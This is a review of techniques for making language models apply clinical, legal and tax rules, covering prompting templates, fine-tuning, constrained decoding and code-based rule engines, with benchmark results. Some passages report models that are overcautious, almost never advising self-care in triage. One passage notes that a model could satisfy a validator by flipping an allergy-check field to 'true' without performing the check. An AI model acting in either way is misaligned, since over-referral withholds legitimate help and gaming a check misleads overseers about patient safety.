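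The default prompt defined the three options and asked for an answer. Another prompt followed recognition-primed decision-making, a theory of how experienced people make quick decisions. The model had to look for a familiar type of case, recall the usual decision and imagine carrying it out. If the decision seemed unlikely to work, it had to change the decision and try again. A prompt based on data-frame theory had the model form an interpretation, look for facts that did not fit and revise the interpretation if necessary.

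Each model answered every case ten times with each prompt, for a total of 13,500 answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and for all ten together.

| Model | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| o3 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
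| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| All ten models | 63.3 | 67.6 | 66.7 |

The models were usually too cautious, and most of the improvement came from cases where self-care was enough. The recognition-primed prompt raised accuracy on those cases from 13.4% to 29.8%. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, almost never advised self-care under any of the prompts. Kopka and Feufel suspect that this version has a stronger tendency to recommend professional care.

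Less caution can be dangerous. GPT-4.1 recognized both emergencies in the set in every run with the default prompt, but with the data-frame prompt it recommended less urgent care in 4 of 20 runs. Two emergencies are too few to reliably estimate how often this kind of mistake happens.

The procedures did not make the answers more repeatable. For GPT-4.1, agreement among the ten runs fell from 0.96 with the default prompt to 0.78 and 0.66 with the other two, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With the default prompt, the model never recommended self-care, so its answers had fewer ways to vary. Across all the models, the prompts did not differ significantly in how often a model repeated its most common recommendation.

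The study also didn't test a plain instruction to think step by step, so for models that normally answer at once, some of the gain may have come from writing any analysis at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because o3 reasons before every answer and still improved by 4.4 points with one procedure and 5.5 with the other.

### Legal reasoning as a prompt

Lawyers have their own standard procedure, IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). They identify the legal question, state the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts and draw a conclusion. A developer can turn these parts into the steps of a prompt, and researchers increasingly do, according to *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026).

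For example, an article of Japanese law makes the legal acts of an adult under guardianship voidable, except for purchases of daily necessities and other acts of day-to-day life. The question is whether a guardian may cancel the adult's purchase of daily necessities.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Issue | May the guardian cancel this purchase? |
| Rule | The person's legal acts are voidable, except for purchases of daily necessities and other everyday acts |
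| Application | The person bought daily necessities, so the exception applies |
| Conclusion | No |

The legal syllogism expresses the same argument in three lines. The major premise is a rule (a guardian can't cancel purchases of daily necessities), the minor premise is a fact (this was such a purchase), and the conclusion follows from the two. But a model that takes only the first half of the article as its major premise can reason validly and still wrongly conclude that the guardian may cancel. A template for this article would need a separate step for the exception.

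*LEGO* (2026) objects more broadly that the single pass through four steps in an IRAC prompt does not represent the connections between legal rules. Legal decisions often depend on several connected rules, and a lawyer may have to reconsider the facts after finding another relevant provision.

The article comes from a set of 264 yes-or-no questions, spanning three years, that *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used to compare methods of legal reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models with a plain prompt and with an IRAC prompt.

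| Model | Plain prompt (%) | IRAC prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.88 | 73.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.59 | 82.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.86 | 80.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.20 | 88.71 |

IRAC raised scores by about one point for the two small models and lowered them slightly for the larger ones. These differences are too small to show whether IRAC generally helps or hurts. IRAC may also have little effect on this task because every question states the issue and includes the relevant article, so the model only has to apply the rule and conclude.

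A structured prompt can guide more of the analysis when a model works through a complete case. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, collected 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading and had models analyze the facts. The first prompt was only a request for a full legal analysis. The second added a sequence of steps written by legal experts: the formation of the inside information, the person's knowledge of it, the trading, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. The third required the model to devise its own sequence and then follow it.

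The expert sequence had very uneven effects on reasoning quality, which another language model scored. Llama3-8B-Chinese rose from 29.63 to 60.37, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 68.50 to 57.70. Sequences that the models devised themselves improved the reasoning more consistently.

This result fits poorly with the view that experts should write the templates. A list of topics may help a weak model cover points it would otherwise miss, but it may also keep a stronger model from organizing an unusual case in its own way. However, the expert sequence listed only topics, without the text of the law or a test for each element of the offense. The scores also measured coherence, and a coherent analysis can still misapply a statute. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a detailed template such as the one for dialysis.

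### Training the rules into the model

A template keeps the rule in the prompt, where people can read it. Some researchers instead train a model on many worked cases until it can apply the rule even when the rule is not in the prompt.

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, wrote templates for scoring rules used in intensive care. One of these rules, the SOFA score, measures organ failure. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points according to the patient's worst measurements in 24 hours, then adds the points. A program filled the template for this calculation with data from real patients, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 15,000 of the resulting examples. The trained model then wrote out the template's steps for new patients.

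The trained model calculated the correct total SOFA score for 97.9% of new patients. The untrained models received the rules and one worked example in their prompts. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 44.1%, and the untrained Llama 3 8B reached 11.1%.

Small errors added up here much as the earlier formula predicts. Qwen3.6-27B scored each of the six organ systems correctly in 65% to 98% of cases. If the errors had been independent, it would have scored all six correctly in about 29% of cases. Its total was right more often than that, probably because errors often affected the same patients or canceled out in the sum. Many of the mistakes came from reading the data. For example, the model found the correct blood pressure value in only 32% of cases.

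The model also learned exceptions in training, such as a change in the score for patients with certain chronic diseases. It still got 97.9% of the totals right, compared with 40.7% for the best untrained model. In a separate test with artificial exceptions, it applied them correctly to diagnosis codes it had not seen, as long as the codes belonged to a familiar class.

The comparison is uneven, however. The trained model was trained on 15,000 examples, while the untrained models were given one example and no written rules for the exceptions. Staniek and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their results show that a small model can learn a numerical rule almost perfectly, but not that training works better than a complete template in the prompt.

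In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a much wider range of medicine. They used language models to extract recommendations from 841 U.S. guideline documents and turn them into decision trees, which they converted into 2,793 short programs. Each program takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action. They ran the programs on invented patients to produce training questions with known answers.

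Some of the questions changed one fact and asked for the new action. For the iron rule, a question might raise a patient's ferritin from 1,150 to 1,250, which changes the correct answer to stopping iron. These questions help because a model could otherwise learn what usually happens to dialysis patients without learning the ferritin limit.

After training, Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.29% to 58.85%. Giving the untrained model retrieved guideline text instead added only 0.8 points. On one benchmark, the trained model corrected 133 wrong answers but got 55 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly.

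A test with unfamiliar guidelines is more relevant to compliance. For each of 300 cases, the models received the guideline passage and all the necessary facts. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, supplied the reference answers. Training raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.3%, so the trained model still chose the wrong action in nearly a third of cases, even though it had been given the rule. When the researchers changed a fact so that the recommendation had to change, the trained model gave the correct new action in 61 of 100 cases, compared with 49 before training.

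The model's explanations were less reliable than its actions. Two language models judged that the written reasoning supported a correct action in only 58.9% and 60.1% of cases, so a clinician could see a correct recommendation with a faulty justification. Staniek and colleagues point out that even a sound explanation from their method would not prove that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

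As with *TemplateRL*, training also makes a rule harder to correct, because editing the written version does not change what the model has learned. If the ferritin limit changed, the developer would have to produce new examples, retrain the model and check that the old limit no longer affects its answers. An auditor also cannot read the limit directly in a trained model, as they can in a template. Such a model can also apply one country's practice in another. All the guidelines behind MedGuideX were from the United States, and models already tend to prefer American recommendations.

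Staniek and colleagues have a reasonable argument for accepting some of these drawbacks. Doctors sometimes correct a score for reasons that no guideline contains, and a model might learn from those corrections before anyone has turned them into a written rule. However, the researchers simulated the corrections instead of collecting them from doctors. The case for training is weaker when a rule is already written. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports that, given the same inputs, code carried out guideline rules more reliably than a language model did.

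## Forcing the output into the template's form

A model can deviate from a template that is only given in its prompt. Constrained decoding enforces the template's form by blocking tokens that would break it as the model generates text.

### How the software blocks a token

The developer defines the valid outputs with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text, or with a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the kind of value each field accepts. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then renormalizes the rest, dividing each probability by their sum so that they add up to 1:

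new P(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all permitted tokens)

Suppose the field for iron therapy accepts only "stop IV iron", "give 100 mg" and "give 200 mg", and each word or number is one token. The table uses made-up probabilities for the patient with ferritin of 1,350 ng/mL.

| Token | Model's probabilities | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| First | "reduce" 0.50, "give" 0.30, "stop" 0.20 | "give" 0.60, "stop" 0.40 |
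| Second, after "give" | "50" 0.70, "100" 0.20, "200" 0.10 | "100" 0.67, "200" 0.33 |
| Third, after "give 100" | "mg" 0.90, "milligrams" 0.10 | "mg" 1.00 |

The model can no longer write "reduce to 50 mg". It writes "give 100 mg" with probability 0.60 × 0.67 × 1.00 = 0.40, "give 200 mg" with probability 0.20, and "stop IV iron" with probability 0.40. All three outputs have the right form, but in 60% of runs the patient would still receive iron.

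Blocking also changed the relative probabilities of the valid answers. Without blocking, "give 100 mg" had a probability of 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.054, and "give 200 mg" had a probability of 0.027. If the model continues "stop" with "IV iron" 90% of the time, "stop IV iron" had a probability of 0.18. That was 69% of the total probability of the valid answers, and blocking cut it to 40%. The software kept "give" because a valid answer can start with it, even though the model would usually have continued with the forbidden "50".

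Some methods try to preserve the model's original relative probabilities for complete valid answers. They approximate these probabilities because sampling from them exactly is intractable (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026, *The Format Tax*).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding, but each accepts only part of the JSON Schema language, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). In its tests, a 369-field schema for company financial filings produced no valid output. A long template may need to be split before a provider's software can enforce it.

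### AMIE's fixed sequence of reasoning

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is probably the best-tested clinical system that uses constrained decoding. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) built it on Gemini 1.5 Flash. One part talks with the patient by text, and another writes the management plan.

The planning part searches 627 documents from two British guideline collections and retrieves about six for each case. Meanwhile, it drafts four plans without the guidelines. It then merges the drafts into a final plan, using the retrieved documents. A JSON schema requires the model to analyze the patient, then set goals, then list tests and treatments. Each item in the plan has a field for citations. For every case, the software rebuilds the list of permitted citations from the retrieved documents,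 so the model cannot cite a guideline that does not exist.

The team compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 simulated cases of three visits each. Actors played the patients, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. At the second visit, the specialists judged the treatments appropriate in 90% of AMIE's cases and 62% of the doctors', and in line with the guidelines in 93% and 75%. The doctors could consult the same guidelines, but they worked in Canada and India and may have known the British recommendations less well. The team also built each case around a pair of guidelines, which suited AMIE because it was designed to retrieve them. The team says AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

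These results do not isolate the effect of the schema. The closest evidence is in the preprint *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), which compared the fixed reasoning structure with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning on 20 other cases. The fixed structure did better, but this comparison tested two ways of reasoning, not generation with and without enforcement. The judge was another Gemini model, which preferred the generated plans to human-written ones by a wide margin whichever method had produced them.

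### A valid form with a forbidden dose inside

In AMIE's published schema, the software restricts which guidelines can be cited, but the recommendation is free text. This guarantees that a cited guideline was among those retrieved, but not that it supports the treatment. At the second visit, the specialists found explicit guideline references for the treatments in 100% of AMIE's cases and judged 93% to be in line with the guidelines. Liévin and colleagues suggest adding components that check whether the citations are correct.

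A developer can close part of this gap by listing the permitted recommendations, as in the iron example. The list has to depend on the case, because "give 100 mg" is right for some patients and forbidden for others. A program could read the ferritin value of 1,350, remove every dose from the list and leave only "stop IV iron". If the program had the right value, the model could not break the ferritin rule, but the program would have made the decision and the model would only be writing it down.

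The developer could instead put the condition into the grammar, so that a ferritin entry above 1,200 permits only "stop IV iron" in the next field. This is weaker protection if the model fills in the ferritin entry, because a miscopied value can still lead to a dose in a valid output.

Such errors are common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into predefined fields. Every model produced valid JSON for more than 84% of the records, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

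*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of enforcing a clinical form with constrained decoding, using 1,342 Portuguese reports on X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries. Each form had ten fields for blood-pressure measurements, and 86.4% of the fields should have stayed empty because nobody had taken the measurement.

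The medical model MedLlama never produced the right form by itself. Constrained decoding corrected the form every time, but the model then found at most about 20% of the measurements. GPT-OSS-20B had no trouble with the form, and enforcing it made the results worse. With the plain prompt, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.877 to 0.723. Based on the reported precision and recall, the number of fields it filled that should have been empty rose from about 240 to about 760. Morgado and colleagues consider this error worse than missing a measurement. A separate check that discarded any number not found in the report removed most of the false entries, but also some correct ones.

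### Leaving room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a strict output format can make answers worse. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must answer in one step, without writing intermediate results. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation in one step.

Determining whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links is probably beyond that limit. The proof shows that no such model can solve this problem for networks of every size if it must answer in one word, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same. A suitable model could solve it if the grammar allowed enough intermediate steps.

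The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs and problems that can grow without limit. A dosing protocol may need only a few comparisons, so the proof does not imply that a model must apply it incorrectly. The proof also does not cover AMIE's schema, because the schema includes free text for analysis.

The practical method in *CRANE* switches the constraint on and off. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker, such as two angle brackets, and the software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on mathematics problems whose answers had to be formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas for four of their nine models.

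| Model | No reasoning, no constraint | Constraint throughout | Free reasoning, no constraint | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE beat the best alternative by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model. The first two columns are nearly equal: when the models weren't reasoning anyway, the constraint changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across all nine. On these problems, a strict grammar therefore lowered accuracy mainly by leaving out the reasoning rather than by blocking tokens.

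The format of the reasoning may also affect accuracy. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* compared plans that a model wrote as JSON with plans in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-405B solved 63.5% of 200 competition mathematics problems with JSON plans and 75.5% with prose plans. Mistral Large's score rose from 67.5% to 76.5%. On a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, the gain was only about two percentage points for either model.

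The original SELF-DISCOVER method, with one JSON structure for the whole task, did much better on the test about other people's beliefs. Llama scored 100% with it and at most 86.35% with a new prose plan for each question. Some of the difference may be because the original method used ten sample questions, while the other plans used at most five. Still, dosing cases resemble one another much as the questions on this test do, so the mathematics result is a poor argument against using a fixed template for dosing.

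### What enforcement costs newer models

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. On mathematics, science and logic questions, six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer in any form. Their accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON and to 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss for these models came from the request. Enforcement accounted for most of their gain in validity, raising the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

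Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average with a requested format than without one, and enforcing JSON did not lower their average scores. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must satisfy many linked conditions. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano often made reasoning errors on these puzzles in free-form answers, and the fixed fields seem to have helped them work through the conditions. Checking a patient against a protocol is probably more like these puzzles than like competition mathematics.

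Enforcement can still fail badly with an unfamiliar format. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, a format that marks fields with tags. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would proceed with the algebra, instead of calculating. When XML was requested but not enforced, the score fell by less than three points.

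Other 2026 measurements differ on where the accuracy loss comes from. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three open models for JSON changed their accuracy by anywhere from +5.7 to −3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model from 0% to 75% but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

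*Constrained Decoding* (2026), by contrast, reports that enforcement consistently improved accuracy when the prompt asked for exactly the format that the grammar required. It argues on theoretical grounds that the software then excludes only invalid outputs. In the iron example, blocking shifted the balance among valid answers because the model had put most of its probability on "reduce" and "50". If the prompt had led the model to put most of its probability on the three permitted answers, there would have been little to redistribute. Mismatched prompts may therefore explain some of the large losses in other experiments, although a model's training probably matters too.

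None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and all of them measured accuracy rather than violations of domain rules. The usual remedy is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. Lee and colleagues found that this raised the open models' accuracy by 6.8 points on average over a single pass. But a model that decides freely can skip the ferritin check, and the second pass would then put the forbidden dose in the right field. Where the steps themselves matter, the developer has to make them part of the required format, as AMIE does, and test whether the chosen model loses accuracy.

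### Letting the model only select and copy

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) goes further and does not let the model word the answer at all. The model first picks one guideline from a list. The software numbers the guideline's lines, the model replies with the numbers of the relevant ones, and a program prints those lines unchanged. For a question about iron and ferritin, the model might reply "14, 17–18", and the clinician would read those lines of the protocol. The answer can't contain an invented dose, because every word comes from the guideline.

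The team tested this method on 96 questions about short guidelines for acute care at University College London Hospital. It compared line numbers with a prompt that told the model to copy the relevant sentences word for word. With GPT-OSS-120B, the line-number answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for direct copying. They were also longer, averaging 109 words instead of 45.

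Three clinicians on the team then checked the answers against the guidelines. They also rated answers from a third prompt, which asked for the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and included any safety-critical information.

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers (%) | Smallest safe set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant or very relevant | 95.8 | 93.7 |
| Just right | 62.5 | 51.0 |
| Minor omission | 8.3 | 18.8 |
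| Major omission | 0 | 16.7 |
| Minor addition | 22.9 | 12.5 |
| Major addition | 6.2 | 1.0 |

The absence of major omissions is the most important result, since leaving out an exception can be as dangerous as inventing a dose. The instructions probably contributed a lot to it. Ive and colleagues describe the line-number method as selecting a minimal set of lines, but the published prompt tells the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt. The other prompt called for as little as possible, so the two results do not show how much the line numbers themselves contributed.

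The method was less convenient with long documents. On 500 questions about guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), GPT-5 mini's answers contained 94% of the reference words but averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. A clinician in a hurry could easily miss the relevant sentence. Another approach had the model draft an answer from memory and then look for sentences that supported or corrected it. Its answers included more of the medical terms and were less than half as long. GPT-4o mini generated the NICE questions, though people reviewed them. The clinicians rated only the hospital answers.

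On 50 questions about cancer care guidelines from Somerset, the line-number answers contained only 57% of the words in the reference answers. Clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words, so the low figure partly reflects differences in phrasing.

Copying prevents invented wording, but the model can still choose the wrong guideline or select a rule without its exception. The study also left out tables and flowcharts, which many dosing protocols rely on. One hospital answer about when a patient with a kidney stone could go home lacked a criterion that was in a table. The clinician also still has to apply the copied rule, for example by checking whether the patient's ferritin is above the 1,200 limit for stopping iron.

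## Letting code apply the rules

A program can reliably compare a patient's ferritin with a protocol's limit if it has the right number. Several research groups therefore use a language model to extract the facts from the text and ordinary code to apply the rule to them.

### One rule and two patients

Suppose a patient already has a standing order for weekly iron. The general rule is that the order continues. The exception is that it stops when ferritin rises above 1,200 ng/mL. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

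continue iron = active order ∧ ¬(ferritin > 1,200)

Two patients each have an active order and a current ferritin of 1,350. The second patient's record also contains a result of 850 from three months earlier, and the model extracts the older result by mistake.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current ferritin | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Ferritin extracted by the model | 1,350 | 850 |
| Is the extracted value above 1,200? | True | False |
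| Active order ∧ ¬(ferritin > 1,200) | True ∧ ¬True = False | True ∧ ¬False = True |
| Output | Stop iron | Continue iron |

The code works correctly both times, but the second patient still gets iron that the rule forbids. The error now occurs in extracting the facts instead of applying the rule, and a range check would not catch it.

The division still has two advantages. The model can't use a low transferrin saturation to justify a dose, because saturation is not in the formula. A reviewer can also check the decision by comparing one extracted number with the record instead of reading a long chain of reasoning.

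### Exceptions to exceptions

Code is especially useful when exceptions have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. A candidate needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's license. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. With ∨ for "or", the formula is

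requirement met = (500 hours ∧ license) ∨ (aged 60 or over ∧ ¬orbital mission) ∨ 1,000 hours

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no license meets the requirement through the last condition. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this candidate in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. Opus wrongly rejected 7 of the 68 candidates in the full set. A prompt aimed at this weakness reduced the wrongful rejections to 4 but added 20 wrongful approvals.

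The rule engine that Simpson and colleagues built for their company, Aethis, matched the reference answers in all 225 of their test scenarios. That result is weak evidence of practical accuracy, because the engine ran the benchmark's own formal rules and received the facts in labeled fields, so nobody had to extract them from text.

The models' disadvantage on such clean inputs may not last. By April, Opus's error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. Unlike a stored rule, which stays the same until someone edits it, a model can get better or worse without notice, which Simpson and colleagues see as a problem for regulated work.

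### Tax cases with hand-written rules

SARA, a set of U.S. tax problems, can be used to measure the errors that remain when the rules are right. It contains nine sections of the tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguity, and short descriptions of taxpayers. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) reports that hand-written rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, produced the correct answer in every case once people had also translated the facts by hand.

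In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used language models to translate the facts. They tested the 100 cases in which the answer is an amount of tax, and required it to be right to the nearest dollar. In the direct method, the model read the statutes and calculated the tax itself. In the divided method, the model translated the case into Prolog, with five similar translated cases as examples, and the hand-written rules were then used to calculate the tax. The system abstained if the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds.

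| Model | Direct: right / wrong | Divided: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 / 91 | 70 / 27 / 3 |

Since the rules were correct, the wrong answers in the last column came from the models' translations of the cases. GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-5 once it no longer had to calculate. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than when it answered directly. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning may have taught such models to work through problems themselves but made them worse at converting text accurately into a fixed format.

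The divided method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given solved examples and statutes that people had spent many hours translating. When GPT-5 had to translate the statutes as well as the facts, without examples, it got 53 cases right, got 13 wrong and abstained on 34. It gave fewer wrong answers than with the direct method, but also fewer right ones. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone having written the rules correctly beforehand.

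Abstaining also costs money. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the average cost per tax return by counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments, and $270, the average cost of filing in the United States, for each abstention. The cost was $15.78 for GPT-5 with the divided method. Requiring two runs to agree cut wrong answers from 9 to 6 but raised abstentions from 5 to 10, and the cost rose to $29.28. The extra abstentions account for the entire increase, so avoiding three errors saved nothing by this measure, which ignores small underpayments. In a clinic, where an error can injure someone, avoiding three errors could be well worth five more abstentions.

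### Logic Sketch Prompting

Some methods presented as having fixed decision logic still leave the decision to the model. One is Logic Sketch Prompting (LSP), which Tripathi (2025) tested on sentences about drug side effects.

The design has three parts. Typed variables hold the facts, each with a set kind of value, such as true or false or a number. Condition checks search the text for a keyword, a pattern, a number beyond some threshold or a phrase with a similar meaning, and they update the variables. A fixed decision function then converts the variables into a label. To decide whether a sentence reports that a drug caused an effect, the function is

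yes = drug ∧ effect ∧ about the patient ∧ (explicit link ∨ temporal link) ∧ ¬negated

In the sentence "The patient developed rash after starting amoxicillin", "after starting" is a temporal link, so the answer is yes even though there is no explicit causal phrase such as "caused by".

In the published prompt, however, the model does all of this itself. It receives five yes-or-no questions, answers them silently and applies the formula to choose a label. The model can misapply the formula as easily as any other instruction, and its silent answers leave no full record of how it answered each question.

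The table shows mean accuracy over two tasks, from 0 to 1. In the zero-shot method, the model answered without examples or written reasoning.

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Logic Sketch Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Mistral | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The zero-shot prompt included an instruction to ignore temporal evidence, so a model that followed it would get the amoxicillin sentence wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting is a fairer comparison, and the checklist beat it by 10 to 18 points. But the checklist also included two worked examples and stated that temporal links count, which the published chain-of-thought prompt did not, so some of the gain probably came from defining the task more clearly. Tripathi shows that a precise checklist can help small models classify sentences, but the experiment does not test what happens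 when code makes the decision.

### Structured decomposition

Sadowski and Chudziak, in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, use code to make the decision. Their system starts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the things and relations a rule mentions. The model finds the relevant entities in a text and records facts about them in this vocabulary. A separate program, the reasoner, then applies the rules.

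One task is to recognize hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. The model might record that a neighbor made a statement at home and that a lawyer is offering it to prove that the neighbor saw the accused. The reasoner combines these facts and classifies the statement as hearsay. The other tasks concern eligibility for clinical trials and whether a scientific text applies a given method to a given problem.

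Across eleven models, the system did better on average than few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples and answers directly. In an ablation, the reasoner added a substantial benefit beyond the structured prompt alone, so this is better evidence for letting code apply the rules than Tripathi's study is.

The improvement came with more false positives. According to a published review of Sadowski and Chudziak's paper, the system found 84.7% of the positive cases, compared with 69.0% for few-shot prompting. But only 79.4% of its positive answers were correct, compared with 85.3% for few-shot prompting. In a clinical trial, that could mean accepting more patients who don't qualify.

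The reviewers also pointed out that the test sets were small and that every rule tested was a simple list of conditions joined by "and". The results therefore don't show how well the method handles exceptions. In a revised version, Sadowski and Chudziak also demonstrate more complex forms of inference, including automatic checks for contradictions.

### LOGicalThought

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with exceptions directly. A language model had to decide whether a set of rules and a described situation supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The rules came from contracts, tax law, clinical trial reports and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

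The model first picks the relevant rules and turns them, along with the facts, into a structured summary. It then translates the summary into a logic program in which an exception can override a general rule. Software corrects simple syntax errors, discards any lines that still won't run and executes the rest. Finally, the model receives the summary, the remaining program and any results, and gives the answer itself.

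This design can break the rules in two ways. If the discarded line contains an exception, the program will apply the general rule where it should not. And even if the program produces the right result, the model can give a different answer.

The full method averaged 73.8% accuracy over six models and four sets of questions, compared with 69.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. The paper describes the gain as 7.4%, a relative improvement. Adding only the logic program raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, and adding only the structured summary raised it by about 0.2.

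LOGicalThought's largest gain over the best simpler prompt was 13.2 points on if-then statements but only 5.5 on statements with exceptions, and on contracts the exception score fell slightly. The reasoning model o3-mini scored higher with ordinary few-shot prompting than with LOGicalThought on both contracts and tax law. The results are probably modest because the model has to write a new program for every question. GPT-5 had the same difficulty when Jurayj and colleagues asked it to translate the tax code.

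### Checking an answer and sending it back

A developer can also let the model write the whole answer and have a validator check it afterwards. If the validator finds an error, it can return the answer to the model with a description of the problem.

*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested such a loop on entries for electronic health records. (A different Shen led the work on MedGuideX.) Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each processed 320 invented cases. The validator checked that every required field was present and that codes, units and numbers were in an accepted format. The model then had up to three attempts to correct any errors.

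Of the 960 outputs, 854 (89.0%) passed without repair. The loop repaired 77 more on the first attempt and 19 on the second, bringing the total to 950 (99.0%). The third attempt repaired none. Shen proposes sending the remaining ten to a person but did not test this.

Nearly all the errors concerned form. For example, a model wrote "BD" for "twice a day" where the system accepted only "BID". Constrained decoding could prevent many such errors during generation. One of the unresolved outputs used the unit mg/kg/hour, which was missing from the list of accepted units, and further attempts by the model could not add it.

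The validator also required a field confirming an allergy check to have the value "true". It would reject an accurate "false" and prompt the model to correct it, which the model could do by changing the value without checking anything. Shen did not assess whether the medical content was correct, so the 99.0% measures compliance with the record format, not the safety of treatment.

Checking content is harder when the answer is free text. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, built a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. It looks for exact matches for dates, identifiers and numbers in the source documents, and measures how close the meaning of ordinary sentences is to the source. It caught over 83% of invented dates, identifiers and numbers and 72% of invented statements, so a sizable minority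 got through.

A validator can use a language model to judge meaning, but then it inherits the model's mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) examined 18 correct answers that its validator had wrongly rejected. In 12 of them, GPT-4.1 had misjudged a requirement about meaning.

### Matching labels in clinical trial reports

PROVE uses a language model more narrowly. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, designed it to find inconsistencies in the tables of clinical trial reports. A typical check recalculates a percentage. If a table reports a side effect in 12 of 80 patients, the percentage beside it should be 15%.

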